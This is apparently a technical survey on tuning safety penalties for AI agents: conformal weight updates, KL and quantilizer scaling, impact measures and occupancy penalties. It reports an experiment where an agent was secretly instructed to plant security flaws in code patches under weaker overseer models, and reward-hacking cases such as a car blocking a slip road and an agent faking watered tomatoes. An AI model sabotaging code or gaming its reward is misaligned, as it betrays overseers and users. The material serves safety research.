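Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so one bad outcome offsets 19 good ones. The rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), which describes how to calibrate an agent's decisions directly, without first calibrating the predictions behind them.

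Adding up the updates over T steps shows why the method works:

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).

The average can stay well above α only if λ keeps growing. But above some value λ̄ the agent always takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss, so λ stops rising. The average loss is therefore at most

α + [(λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1]/T.

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. But every action other than the baseline must have a penalty above zero, because no weight can deter an action that the overseers score exactly like the baseline.

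In the three-plan example, the agent meets the target by taking the large plan in some rounds and doing nothing in the rest. The large plan counts as a bad outcome, α and η are both 0.1, and λ starts at 0. The agent takes the large plan 23 times in a row before λ passes 2. From then on, it takes the large plan about once every ten rounds and does nothing in the others. After 1,000 rounds it has taken the large plan 120 times, just under the bound of 121. It never takes the middle plan, because that plan is not the best choice at any value λ reaches.

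Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and for about half the issues it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten Claude Haiku 4.5 overseers, each of which saw only four randomly chosen files from the project, scored each patch. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the solve rate from ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the baseline and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

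| Target α | Flawed patches used | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stays close to the target, as the theory predicts. But the overseers' judgement adds little, because the method solves at most about four more issues than random choice would. Its main advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know the 55% figure beforehand. When the chance of sabotage was raised from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a 5% target, the method let through 6.1% flawed patches during the dangerous phase, compared with 18.2% for an adaptive majority vote among the overseers.

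The experiments also show that a value of λ carries over poorly from one setting to another. In two text-based games with ethical choices, the same target of α = 0.10 led to average peak weights of 0.57 in one game and 0.76 in the other. Each overseer also adds to the penalty, so the method needs a smaller λ when the panel is larger.

A simulation with changing seasons compared an adjustable weight λ with a fixed one. An agent crossed a grid of cells inhabited by animals, which were numerous in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, it harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ and a target of 22.5%, it harmed them on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. On the same winter map, the agent with the adjustable weight explored 36 cells, compared with 19 for the agent with the fixed weight, but did almost three times as much harm. The agent uses the target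 rate as an allowance, even when it could easily do less harm.

For the same reason, Overman and Bayati say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong and falls after every safe step. In the three-plan example, starting at λ = 2 instead of 0 avoids the initial run of 23 large plans, but after the agent does nothing once, λ drops to 1.99 and the agent takes the large plan.

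## Which settings survive a change in the scale or shape of the score

A setting that suits one task can be wrong for another just because similar preferences are scored with different numbers. For example, an electricity company can count outages per month or per year, and a retrained reward model may produce scores on a new scale. If β has to change when the numbers change and q doesn't, no formula containing only β and q can convert one into the other.

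### The unit of each setting

The quantile size q is a fraction and n is a count, so both are pure numbers. The KL budget δ is in nats, which come from ratios of probabilities and don't depend on the units of the score. β and λ do depend on those units, because β is in score per nat and λ is in score per unit of impact.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that lose utility for the information they process when making decisions. Their inverse temperature, a term from physics, corresponds to 1/β, and they describe it as a "conversion factor between units of information and units of utility". *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes it as an exchange rate and measures information in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a penalty of 0.5 per nat equals 0.347 per bit.

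Penalty weights have the same units as the score, while q and n have no units, so the earlier formulas relating them depend on the range of the scores. For scores uniform on [0, 1], a penalty of γ on the logarithm of the largest density ratio gives q = 2γ, and best-of-n resembles Boltzmann tilting when n is close to 1/β. If the scores are uniform over a range of width r, the formulas become q = 2γ/r and n ≈ r/β.

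The table shows how to adjust each setting so that the system behaves as it did before the change. B is a limit on the impact of a single plan, and c and k are positive numbers. The fifth column assumes that each action's score is known for certain.

| Setting | Unit | Add a constant to the score | Multiply the score by c | Apply an increasing function to the score | Multiply the impact measure by k |
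|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | none | keep | keep | keep | – |
| n | none | keep | keep | keep | – |
| δ | nats | keep | keep | same limit, but a different policy | – |
| β | score per nat | keep | multiply by c | usually no value works | – |
| B | impact | keep | keep | keep | multiply by k |
| λ | score per unit of impact | keep | multiply by c | usually no value works | divide by k |

The same test applies to less common settings. In the bounded-ratio method of Ao and colleagues, the limits on the density ratio are pure numbers and don't depend on the score's scale, but the barrier weight τ divides the score, so it has to be scaled by the same factor as the score.

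### Adding a constant and multiplying by c

In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5, Boltzmann tilting changes their probabilities to 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, which is a divergence of 0.297 nats from the base distribution.

With β = 0.5, adding 10 to every score multiplies every factor exp(U/β) by e²⁰, but the normalizing constant Z cancels this, so the probabilities stay the same. Quantilizers and best-of-n don't change either, because the order of the scores is the same. In a task with many steps, though, the total added must be the same whatever the agent does. An extra 0.1 for each step until the task ends would reward the agent for not finishing.

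Multiplying every score by 10 has a large effect if β stays at 0.5. The probability of C rises from 34.3% to 99.99%, and the divergence rises to 2.30 nats. Raising β to 5 restores the original policy, because

E[cU] − cβ · KL = c · (E[U] − β · KL).

On either scale, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 takes C 40% of the time and B 60%, and a KL budget of 0.297 nats gives the original tilted policy. Only the budget's Lagrange multiplier changes, from 0.5 to 5.

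Like β, the impact weight λ has to change with the scale of the score. With λ = 0.67, the robot in the hall chose the workshop's tool, worth 0.8, over the storeroom's, worth 1. If both values are multiplied by ten, to 8 and 10, the robot locks itself in the storeroom unless λ is above 3.27.

Ortega and Braun prove a theorem about the reverse problem, which is how the score must change if β changes from β₁ to β₂ and the policy stays the same. In the notation used here, the new score is

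V(a) = U(a) − (β₁ − β₂) · ln[π(a)/π0(a)].

This looks like a new kind of transformation, but substituting the tilting formula for the logarithm gives

V(a) = (β₂/β₁) · U(a) + (β₁ − β₂) · ln Z,

which is a multiplication followed by adding a constant. Going from β = 0.5 to β = 5 in the example gives V = 10U − 3.45, and the constant keeps the penalized score at 0.384. It follows that nobody can work out both the score and β from a tilted policy. The policy reveals only the ratio U/β, up to a constant.

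Ortega and Braun also interpret the inverse temperature as a number of samples. They prove that Boltzmann tilting and taking the best of 1/β draws become almost identical as 1/β grows. They converge because both rules eventually choose the top action every time. At ordinary settings the two rules differ, and only tilting depends on the scale of the scores. With 1/β = 2, tilting takes C 34% of the time and best-of-2 takes it 19% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the tilting figure to 99.99% and leaves the best-of-2 figure at 19%.

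### Applying an increasing function

Squaring the three scores gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which keeps their order, so best-of-n and the quantilizer choose exactly as before. But the best policy within a budget of 0.297 nats changes. The probability of B falls from 0.379 to 0.275 because B is now worth much less than C, while the probability of A rises to 0.342 and that of C to 0.382. The budget still limits the divergence from π0 to 0.297 nats, so a designer who cares only about that distance can keep the same budget.

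Once the scores are squared, no value of β restores the old policy. Under that policy, the log density ratio rises by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. Tilting makes these steps proportional to the steps in the score, which are now 0.25 and 0.75, so they can't both equal 1.

With an impact penalty, applying an increasing function to the score can change which plans the agent can choose. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 4 and 10 and impacts of 0, 3 and 5, the agent did not choose the middle plan at any λ. Taking square roots turns the scores into 0, 2 and 3.16, and the middle plan becomes the best choice for λ between 0.58 and 0.67. With an impact budget of 3, the agent chooses the middle plan under both sets of scores.

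### Quantilizers and uncertain outcomes

The claim that q survives every increasing function has an exception when an action can have several outcomes. A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score, and applying the function to each outcome's score before averaging can change that ranking.

Suppose action X always scores 0.5, while action Y scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each has a base probability of 0.1, and every other action scores less. The expected scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes X. If the designer squares the score of every outcome, the expected scores become 0.25 and 0.4, and the same quantilizer always takes Y. If the designer instead squares the expected scores, they become 0.25 and 0.16, and the quantilizer still takes X.

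Multiplying the score by a positive number and adding a constant is the only kind of change that is sure to preserve the order of every pair of uncertain actions. Applying a function that flattens out at high scores, such as a logarithm, shifts the ranking towards safe actions, and applying one that steepens shifts it towards gambles. Either change alters the system's risk preference without changing q, but the ratio cap still holds, so the quantilizer's expected cost is still at most ten times that of π0.

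Best-of-n has the same weakness if it ranks actions by expected score. The problem seldom arises with language models, because the reward model gives each finished response a single score, with no uncertain outcomes to average over.

### What SCALE normalizes in attainable utility preservation

An impact penalty also depends on the units of the impact measure. If you measure the odd jobs from the earlier example in minutes instead of hours, a λ of $10 per hour becomes about $0.17 per minute, and a budget of 3 hours becomes 180 minutes.

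Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact with auxiliary rewards, which have units of their own. Turner and colleagues prove two results about changing these numbers. In the first, the designer replaces every auxiliary reward R_i with cR_i + b. Each Q-value becomes

cQ_i + b/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The penalty is a sum of differences between Q-values, so the constant cancels and the penalty is simply multiplied by c. In the second result, the designer replaces the main reward R with cR + b. Multiplying λ by c then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as in the robot's case. Turner calls these equivariance properties in his thesis.

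Dividing by SCALE removes the factor c from the first result. The result is also independent of b if SCALE is the penalty of some mild action, because b cancels there too. The experiments instead used the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, where b doesn't cancel. The table shows the effect on the robot in the hall, whose three auxiliary rewards are for being in each of the three rooms.

| Change to the auxiliary rewards | SCALE | Scaled penalty, workshop | Scaled penalty, storeroom | λ above which the robot chooses the workshop |
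|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 0.104 | 0.714 | 0.33 |
| Multiply all three by 10 | 28 | 0.104 | 0.714 | 0.33 |
| Add 0.1 per step to all three | 5.8 | 0.050 | 0.345 | 0.68 |
| Multiply only the storeroom's by 10 | 10.9 | 0.101 | 0.266 | 1.21 |

Adding 0.1 per step doesn't change what the robot would do to pursue any auxiliary goal, but it raises every Q-value by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which makes SCALE larger and the scaled penalty smaller. With λ = 0.67, the robot now locks itself in the storeroom. The proposition doesn't cover the last row, because it applies only when every auxiliary reward is multiplied by the same c. SCALE doesn't affect the main reward, so λ still has to change with the value of the task.

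In a later experiment in Turner's thesis, the episode continued after the agent reached its goal, so the agent could collect the reward many times. Turner compensated by multiplying the reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004, and set λ to 0.01. By the second result, this is equivalent to λ = 2.5 with the original reward. Neither value of λ is comparable with the 0.67 of the first experiments, because the later penalty was an average over auxiliary rewards and was not divided by SCALE.

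### Replacing a score with its rank

A designer can remove the units of the score before applying β. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each response's reward with its quantile, which is the probability that a response from the base model to the same prompt scores no higher. Any increasing function of the reward leaves the quantile unchanged. If ties are negligible, quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalizing constant is then

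Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

This formula doesn't depend on the prompt or the reward model, so β alone determines the KL divergence, which is 1.30 nats at β = 0.1 and 3.61 nats at β = 0.01. By contrast, in the earlier example with right-or-wrong scores, the same β gave divergences from 0.11 to 5.71 nats.

Knowing Z also makes training simpler. Direct preference optimization compares two responses so that the unknown Z cancels. With quantile rewards, Z is known, so the tilting formula gives an exact target for each response on its own. At β = 0.1, a response at the top rank should become 10 times as likely as under π0, and a median response should become 0.067 times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that estimating Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1.

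They trained 225 models with each of four methods. On a test set of programming problems, their method passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization and 20.9% for the starting model. In the chat tests, their method had the highest length-adjusted win rate on both datasets with a Llama model, but was level with the best alternatives with a Mistral model. The chat training used only one or three base responses per prompt to estimate quantiles. With one response, the estimate is always 0 or 1, so the training rewards were far from uniform. The results are evidence that the method trains good models, but they don't test whether β produced the predicted divergence.

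Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use the same idea with ties counting half, and call the result a calibrated reward. They then apply a function Φ to the rank, chosen to suit how people will use the model. They prove that the KL divergence depends only on Φ and β:

KL = (1/β) · ∫ Φ(u) e^(Φ(u)/β) du / ∫ e^(Φ(u)/β) du − ln ∫ e^(Φ(u)/β) du,

with each integral running from 0 to 1. The choice of Φ matters. At β = 0.1, using the rank itself gives 1.30 nats, and using its square gives 1.87.

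To check whether raw rewards need this treatment, Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with their ranks. Scores and ranks differed substantially on most prompts, and the size of the difference varied, so a single β on the raw scores would have restrained the model differently on each prompt. Training on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL than the alternatives in two dialogue tasks, and about the same trade-off in summarization. With Φ(u) = e^(10u), designed for use with best-of-4, win rates were higher than those of the best alternative by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries.

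Ranks estimated from samples have limited resolution. With 100 base responses per prompt, a new response in the top 1% and one in the top 0.1% will often both beat all 100 and get the same rank. This matters little at β = 0.1, but a divergence of 4.6 nats requires a β of about 0.004, and that setting depends on differences between ranks that 100 samples can't measure.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

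Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, removes the units in a different way. It draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. Multiplying all rewards by 10 then has no effect. But dividing the reward by σ while leaving the KL penalty alone gives

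E[U]/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · (E[U] − βσ · KL),

so the effective KL coefficient for that prompt is βσ.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation σ works well if they are normally distributed, because tilting doesn't change σ and the divergence is 1/(2β²) nats for every prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ depends on the share of right answers, and so does the effective KL coefficient, βσ. With β = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.05 for a group of 64 answers that is half right, and 0.012 for one with a single right answer. The penalty also weakens as the model gets close to answering correctly every time, because σ is just as small for a group with a single wrong answer.

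*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks the training signal from a group with one right answer nearly threefold for groups of 8, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. The range can be wider with a reward model. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 on one prompt and 2 on another, the effective coefficients differ by a factor of 200.

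The restraint is therefore weakest on prompts where the responses score almost the same. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that these prompts also have the noisiest updates, because the minimum noise is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Other things being equal, a prompt with σ = 0.1 has 25 times the minimum noise of one with σ = 0.5.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two ways of treating σ. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to an update. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), training without this division maximizes the average pass rate, with no extra weight on prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

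*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) distinguishes dividing by each prompt's own σ from dividing by one σ for all prompts. Both remove the score's units, but only the second keeps the effective β equal across prompts. The paper also tests drawing prompts in proportion to their σ and then dividing by it, which on average cancels the extra weight that the division gives low-variance prompts. If training applies the KL penalty each time it draws a prompt, the prompt's effective coefficient is still βσ, because drawing a prompt less often reduces its reward signal and its penalty equally.

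The evidence on how much the division matters is mixed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, under which training settles on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, theory predicts that one answer will have a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it, and a 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695 with it. So the division can change the final policy as well as the speed of training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached an accuracy of 0.526 with standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs of Dr. GRPO. Those runs lasted only 80 steps and accuracy was still changing, so they are weak evidence about the final policy.

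### What a rank leaves out

The main objection to ranks is that they discard how much better one response is than another. Suppose the scores on one prompt are uniform between 0.50 and 0.51, and on another between 0 and 1. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.30 nats on both prompts, but the average score on the first rises by only 0.004. With raw scores and the same β, the divergence on the first prompt would be 0.0004 nats. Ranks keep the divergence equal across prompts, even where there is almost nothing to gain.

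The problem is worse when successes are rare. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. Matrenok and colleagues' definition gives wrong answers a quantile of 0.99 and right answers a quantile of 1. With β = 0.1, that gap of 0.01 raises the chance of a right answer only to 1.1%. Balashankar and colleagues count ties as half, which widens the gap to 0.5 and raises the chance to 60%. With raw scores of 0 and 1, the chance rises to 99.6%. Anyone using ranks for right-or-wrong tasks therefore has to decide how to treat ties, and that decision can matter more than β.

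Comparisons carry some information about the size of a reward gap, though defenders of ranks can argue that the size may mean nothing. Sriraman and Block prefer scale-free error measures partly because reward models learn only from comparisons. But the usual model of preferences assumes that the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 0.4 means 60% of people prefer it and a gap of 4.6 means 99% do. Ranks treat these two gaps alike if the same share of base responses falls between the scores. Applying a function such as Φ to the ranks can put more weight on the best responses, but it uses the same curve for every prompt, so it can't restore the difference between a prompt where the choice matters and one where it doesn't.

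## Whether an impact penalty can be written as a divergence

If an impact penalty were a divergence between two distributions, a designer could treat the impact weight λ as another β. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks like the best candidate, because its penalty compares what follows an action with what follows doing nothing.

### AUP as a difference between expected values

Suppose each auxiliary reward R_i depends only on the state, as in the 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues. The Q-value of action a in state s is then the reward for being in s plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

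Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s) + γ · E[V_i(s′)], with s′ drawn from P_a.

P_a is the distribution of the next state after action a, and V_i(s′) is the most the agent can expect to collect under R_i from s′ onwards. The no-op ∅ has the same first term, so the term cancels when AUP subtracts one Q-value from the other:

Penalty(s, a) = γ · Σ |E_{P_a}[V_i] − E_{P_∅}[V_i]|.

The penalty therefore depends only on the expected values of a few functions under two next-state distributions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances of this kind. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in expected value over a class F of functions:

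distance(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| for f in F.

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the result is twice the total variation distance. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between outcomes, the result is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

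AUP adds up the differences instead of taking the largest, but the sum can be rewritten as a maximum. Each choice of plus or minus signs for the V_i gives a single function, their signed sum. The difference in this function is largest when the signs make every V_i's difference count as positive, and that largest value equals AUP's sum. AUP's penalty is therefore exactly an integral probability metric, and SCALE only changes its units within each state.

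In the example of the robot in the hall, the best signs for the workshop are plus for the workshop's goal and minus for the other two. The combined function is −0.71 in the workshop and −1 in the hall, and the difference of 0.29 is the workshop's penalty. (That example counts rewards in full on arrival, so there is no factor of γ.)

Relative reachability is similar to these metrics, but it counts only losses of reachability, so it is not symmetric as a metric must be. The average loss is 0.633 if the baseline is the hall and the robot is locked in the storeroom, but 0.033 if the baseline is the storeroom and the robot is in the hall.

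The argument also fails for Overman and Bayati's version of AUP, which accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values. An overseer can give different scores to two patches that make a program behave identically, so the penalty needn't be a distance between outcomes.

### Why AUP's penalty isn't KL or a similar divergence

KL, chi-squared and total variation belong to a family called φ-divergences. Each one averages a convex function φ of the density ratio:

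D_φ(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q(x) · φ(P(x)/Q(x)).

A φ-divergence depends on the probabilities of outcomes but not on what the outcomes are, so in a deterministic world it can give the same value to a move the robot can undo and one it can't. When the robot moves, it is certain to be in a different room from the one it would be in if it waited. Sriperumbudur and colleagues set the divergence to infinity whenever P gives probability to an outcome that Q rules out, so the KL divergence between the next-state distributions is infinite for both the workshop and the storeroom. Total variation, which is computed from the differences in probability, is 1 for both. AUP's penalty is 0.29 for the workshop and 2 for the storeroom, because the robot can leave the workshop but not the storeroom.

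An integral probability metric can also be zero for two different distributions, whereas KL is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for the storeroom goal, with a value of 0.9 in the hall, 0.81 in the workshop and 1 in the storeroom. Pressing a faulty door control locks the robot in the storeroom 47.4% of the time and sends it to the workshop otherwise. The expected value is 0.9, the same as for waiting, so the penalty for pressing the control is zero even though the outcomes differ.

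If the robot instead chose between the two rooms by flipping its own weighted coin, its average penalty would be 0.095, because AUP takes the absolute value separately for each action. More auxiliary rewards make such cancellation less likely but can't rule it out in a large world. With 30 auxiliary rewards and more than 31 states, for example, there are always some pairs of different distributions with a penalty of zero.

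Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove how little the two families overlap. Let F be any class of real-valued measurable functions, and let φ be any convex function that is continuous at 0 and finite at every positive number. The metric for F equals the divergence for φ, for all pairs of distributions with densities relative to a common measure, if and only if one of two conditions holds:

- F consists of all functions whose absolute value is at most (c₂ − c₁)/2, and φ(u) is c₁(u − 1) for u up to 1 and c₂(u − 1) for u above 1, where c₁ < c₂ < ∞.
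- F consists of the constant functions, and φ(u) = c(u − 1) for some number c.

Under the first condition, both distances equal (c₂ − c₁) times the total variation. Under the second, the distance between any two distributions is zero. (A smaller class that always reaches the same maximum gives the same distance.) Total variation is therefore the only useful measure that belongs to both families.

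The proof uses symmetry and the triangle inequality, which every integral probability metric satisfies. Among φ-divergences, only multiples of total variation satisfy both. KL is not symmetric, since it was 0.347 nats in one direction and 0.277 in the other for the policies over A, B and C. The Rényi divergence of order ∞, which is not a φ-divergence, is also asymmetric, with ln 4 in one direction and ln 2 in the other.

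AUP becomes a divergence only when it no longer measures what the agent can still do later. This happens when every state has its own auxiliary reward and the future is discounted so heavily that only the next state counts. Each V_i is then 1 in its own state and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty is proportional to total variation. For the robot, the workshop and the storeroom would have the same penalty. Turner and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments, where a low discount factor produced a large penalty for just moving.

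One could also use the no-op as the base distribution π0, giving "do nothing" a probability of 1. Every other policy then has infinite KL divergence from π0, and a quantilizer can only do nothing. AUP with a moderate λ, however, still lets the robot fetch the tool from the workshop.

### Absorbing the impact term into the base distribution

A system can have an impact penalty and a KL penalty at the same time:

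maximize E_π[U] − λ · E_π[d] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The impact term can then move inside the logarithm of the KL term, because λ · d(a) equals −β times the logarithm of exp(−λd(a)/β). The last two terms become

−β · Σ π(a) ln{π(a)/[π0(a) · exp(−λd(a)/β)]}.

The expression in square brackets doesn't add up to 1, so divide it by its total W to get a new base distribution:

π0′(a) = π0(a) · exp(−λd(a)/β)/W.

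The objective is now

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π0′) + β ln W.

Since W doesn't depend on π, the system behaves exactly as if it had only a KL penalty, measured from a base distribution that already gives high-impact actions low probability.

The three plans used earlier have scores of 0, 4 and 10 and impacts of 0, 3 and 5. The table shows the effect of adding an impact penalty with λ = 2 to a KL penalty with β = 10.

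| Plan | Original base | Best policy without the impact penalty | Reweighted base | Best policy with the impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.522 | 0.355 |
| Middle | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.290 |
| Large | 0.333 | 0.522 | 0.192 | 0.355 |

The exchange rate between impact and nats, λ/β, depends on a β that the designer chose separately, so it doesn't establish a single scale. Here the rate is 0.2 nats per unit of impact. With β = 1, the same λ and impact measure give 2 nats per unit, and without a KL penalty the rate doesn't exist.

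The same algebra can absorb any function of the action into the base distribution. If it absorbs the score U, the new base distribution is the Boltzmann-tilted policy itself. Absorbing the impact penalty therefore does not show that impact is a divergence, because the same argument would show that the score is one too.

The rewriting also replaces the base distribution the designer trusted. In the example, the new base does nothing 1.57 times as often as the old one. A quantilizer built on the new base would have a ratio cap of 1.57/q relative to π0, so it would protect less well against harms nobody has specified. This matters if doing nothing is sometimes harmful, for example when a patient needs treatment.

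### What an impact penalty lacks

The KL penalty itself splits into two parts:

β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β · Σ π(a) ln[1/π0(a)] − β · entropy of π.

The first part has the same form as an impact penalty because it assigns each action a fixed penalty, ln[1/π0(a)], which is large for actions that the base rarely takes. The entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Subtracting β times the entropy from the penalty rewards the system for spreading probability over several actions.

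In the earlier example, actions A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5, subtracting only the first part leaves −0.255 for A, −0.102 for B and −0.151 for C, so the system always takes B. When the entropy is included, the system takes B only 38% of the time.

An impact penalty on its own has no entropy term, and the objective is

Σ π(a) · [U(a) − λ · d(a)].

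This is linear in π. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so always taking the action with the highest penalized score is optimal. Randomizing is also unnecessary over many steps, because AUP only changes the reward function. The problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, and every finite, discounted one has a deterministic optimal policy.

Boltzmann tilting gives a positive probability to every action that π0 might take, however small β is, so no β can reproduce an impact penalty with a single best action unless π0 was already certain to take that action.

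### Penalizing unusual states instead of unusual actions

Impact concerns where an agent's actions lead, so a divergence may approximate impact better if it compares the states that two policies visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) developed this idea as a defence against misleading proxy scores. Its penalty compares the two policies' occupancy measures, the same shares of time used in the earlier proof about constrained Markov decision processes.

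Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward during ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, high average speed usually goes with short journeys. An agent trained on average speed made a car stop forever on the motorway's slip road, so that traffic on the main road never had to slow down for merging cars. Human drivers almost never do this, so the designer had no reason to notice that the proxy would be wrong in that case.

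Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Measure each in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then the true reward improves by at least

(1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, like the earlier argument about squared error. The difference between the proxy and r times the true reward has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy, so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) under the new one.

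With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any. The bound also gives a coefficient for the penalty on √χ², equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so the coefficient rescales with the score when the designer changes its units.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities have no comparable guarantee. For any φ-divergence, and however steeply the penalty rises with it, there is a case where the penalized objective improves and the true reward falls.

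The construction has a good state and a bad one, and the proxy scores the bad one higher. Two other states, which the proxy ranks correctly, keep the overall correlation at r. From the good state, the base policy moves to the bad state with a probability of 1% per step and never returns. A new policy raises this probability to 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in the pair falls from 50% to 33%. The action probabilities barely change, and their KL divergence in the good state is only 0.0039 nats per step. The proxy gain outweighs a penalty on this divergence unless the coefficient is above about 250. With r = 0.5, the proxy gain is 0.083 and the penalty on state occupancy is 0.144, so an agent with the occupancy penalty does better by keeping the base policy.

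The experiments covered five tasks. The traffic task used the proxy described above. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a gridworld, the agent could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The last task trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model, and a much larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty.

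| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

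The occupancy penalty shows its clearest benefit in the diabetes task. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Switching from KL to chi-squared while still penalizing actions didn't help, with a result of −74.8. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty recovered only about a ninth of the possible improvement.

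For the language model, action and occupancy divergences are the same, because the model receives one prompt and gives one response. The two KL divergences also agree, up to a constant factor, when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The divergences can differ for agents that use tools, because their environments can be random and the same state can be reached by several routes.

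Comparing occupancies also works better for the robot in the hall. The staff often enter the storeroom, but they come out again. If they spend 10% of their time there and the robot spends all of its time there, the KL divergence of the robot's occupancy from the staff's is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The penalty still measures how unusual a state is, so it misses damage that looks ordinary. For example, if programmers often work with half-empty folders, an agent that deletes the only copy of some old files ends up in a common state.

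### Later tests of occupancy penalties

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the correlation setting by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. They calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r and train the policy against it. In standardized units, the guaranteed gain becomes

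r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this gives 0.458 instead of 0.375. The improvement comes from removing the part of the movement that the proxy gain already accounts for. The resulting penalty depends on the proxy as well as the density ratios, so it is no longer a φ-divergence.

Their best setting of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 for traffic and 0.48 for diabetes, so a weight that suits one task may not suit another. They also found that policies trained with the original method still visited states that the base policy never reaches, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The network that estimates the density ratios was undertrained, and training it longer reduced these visits.

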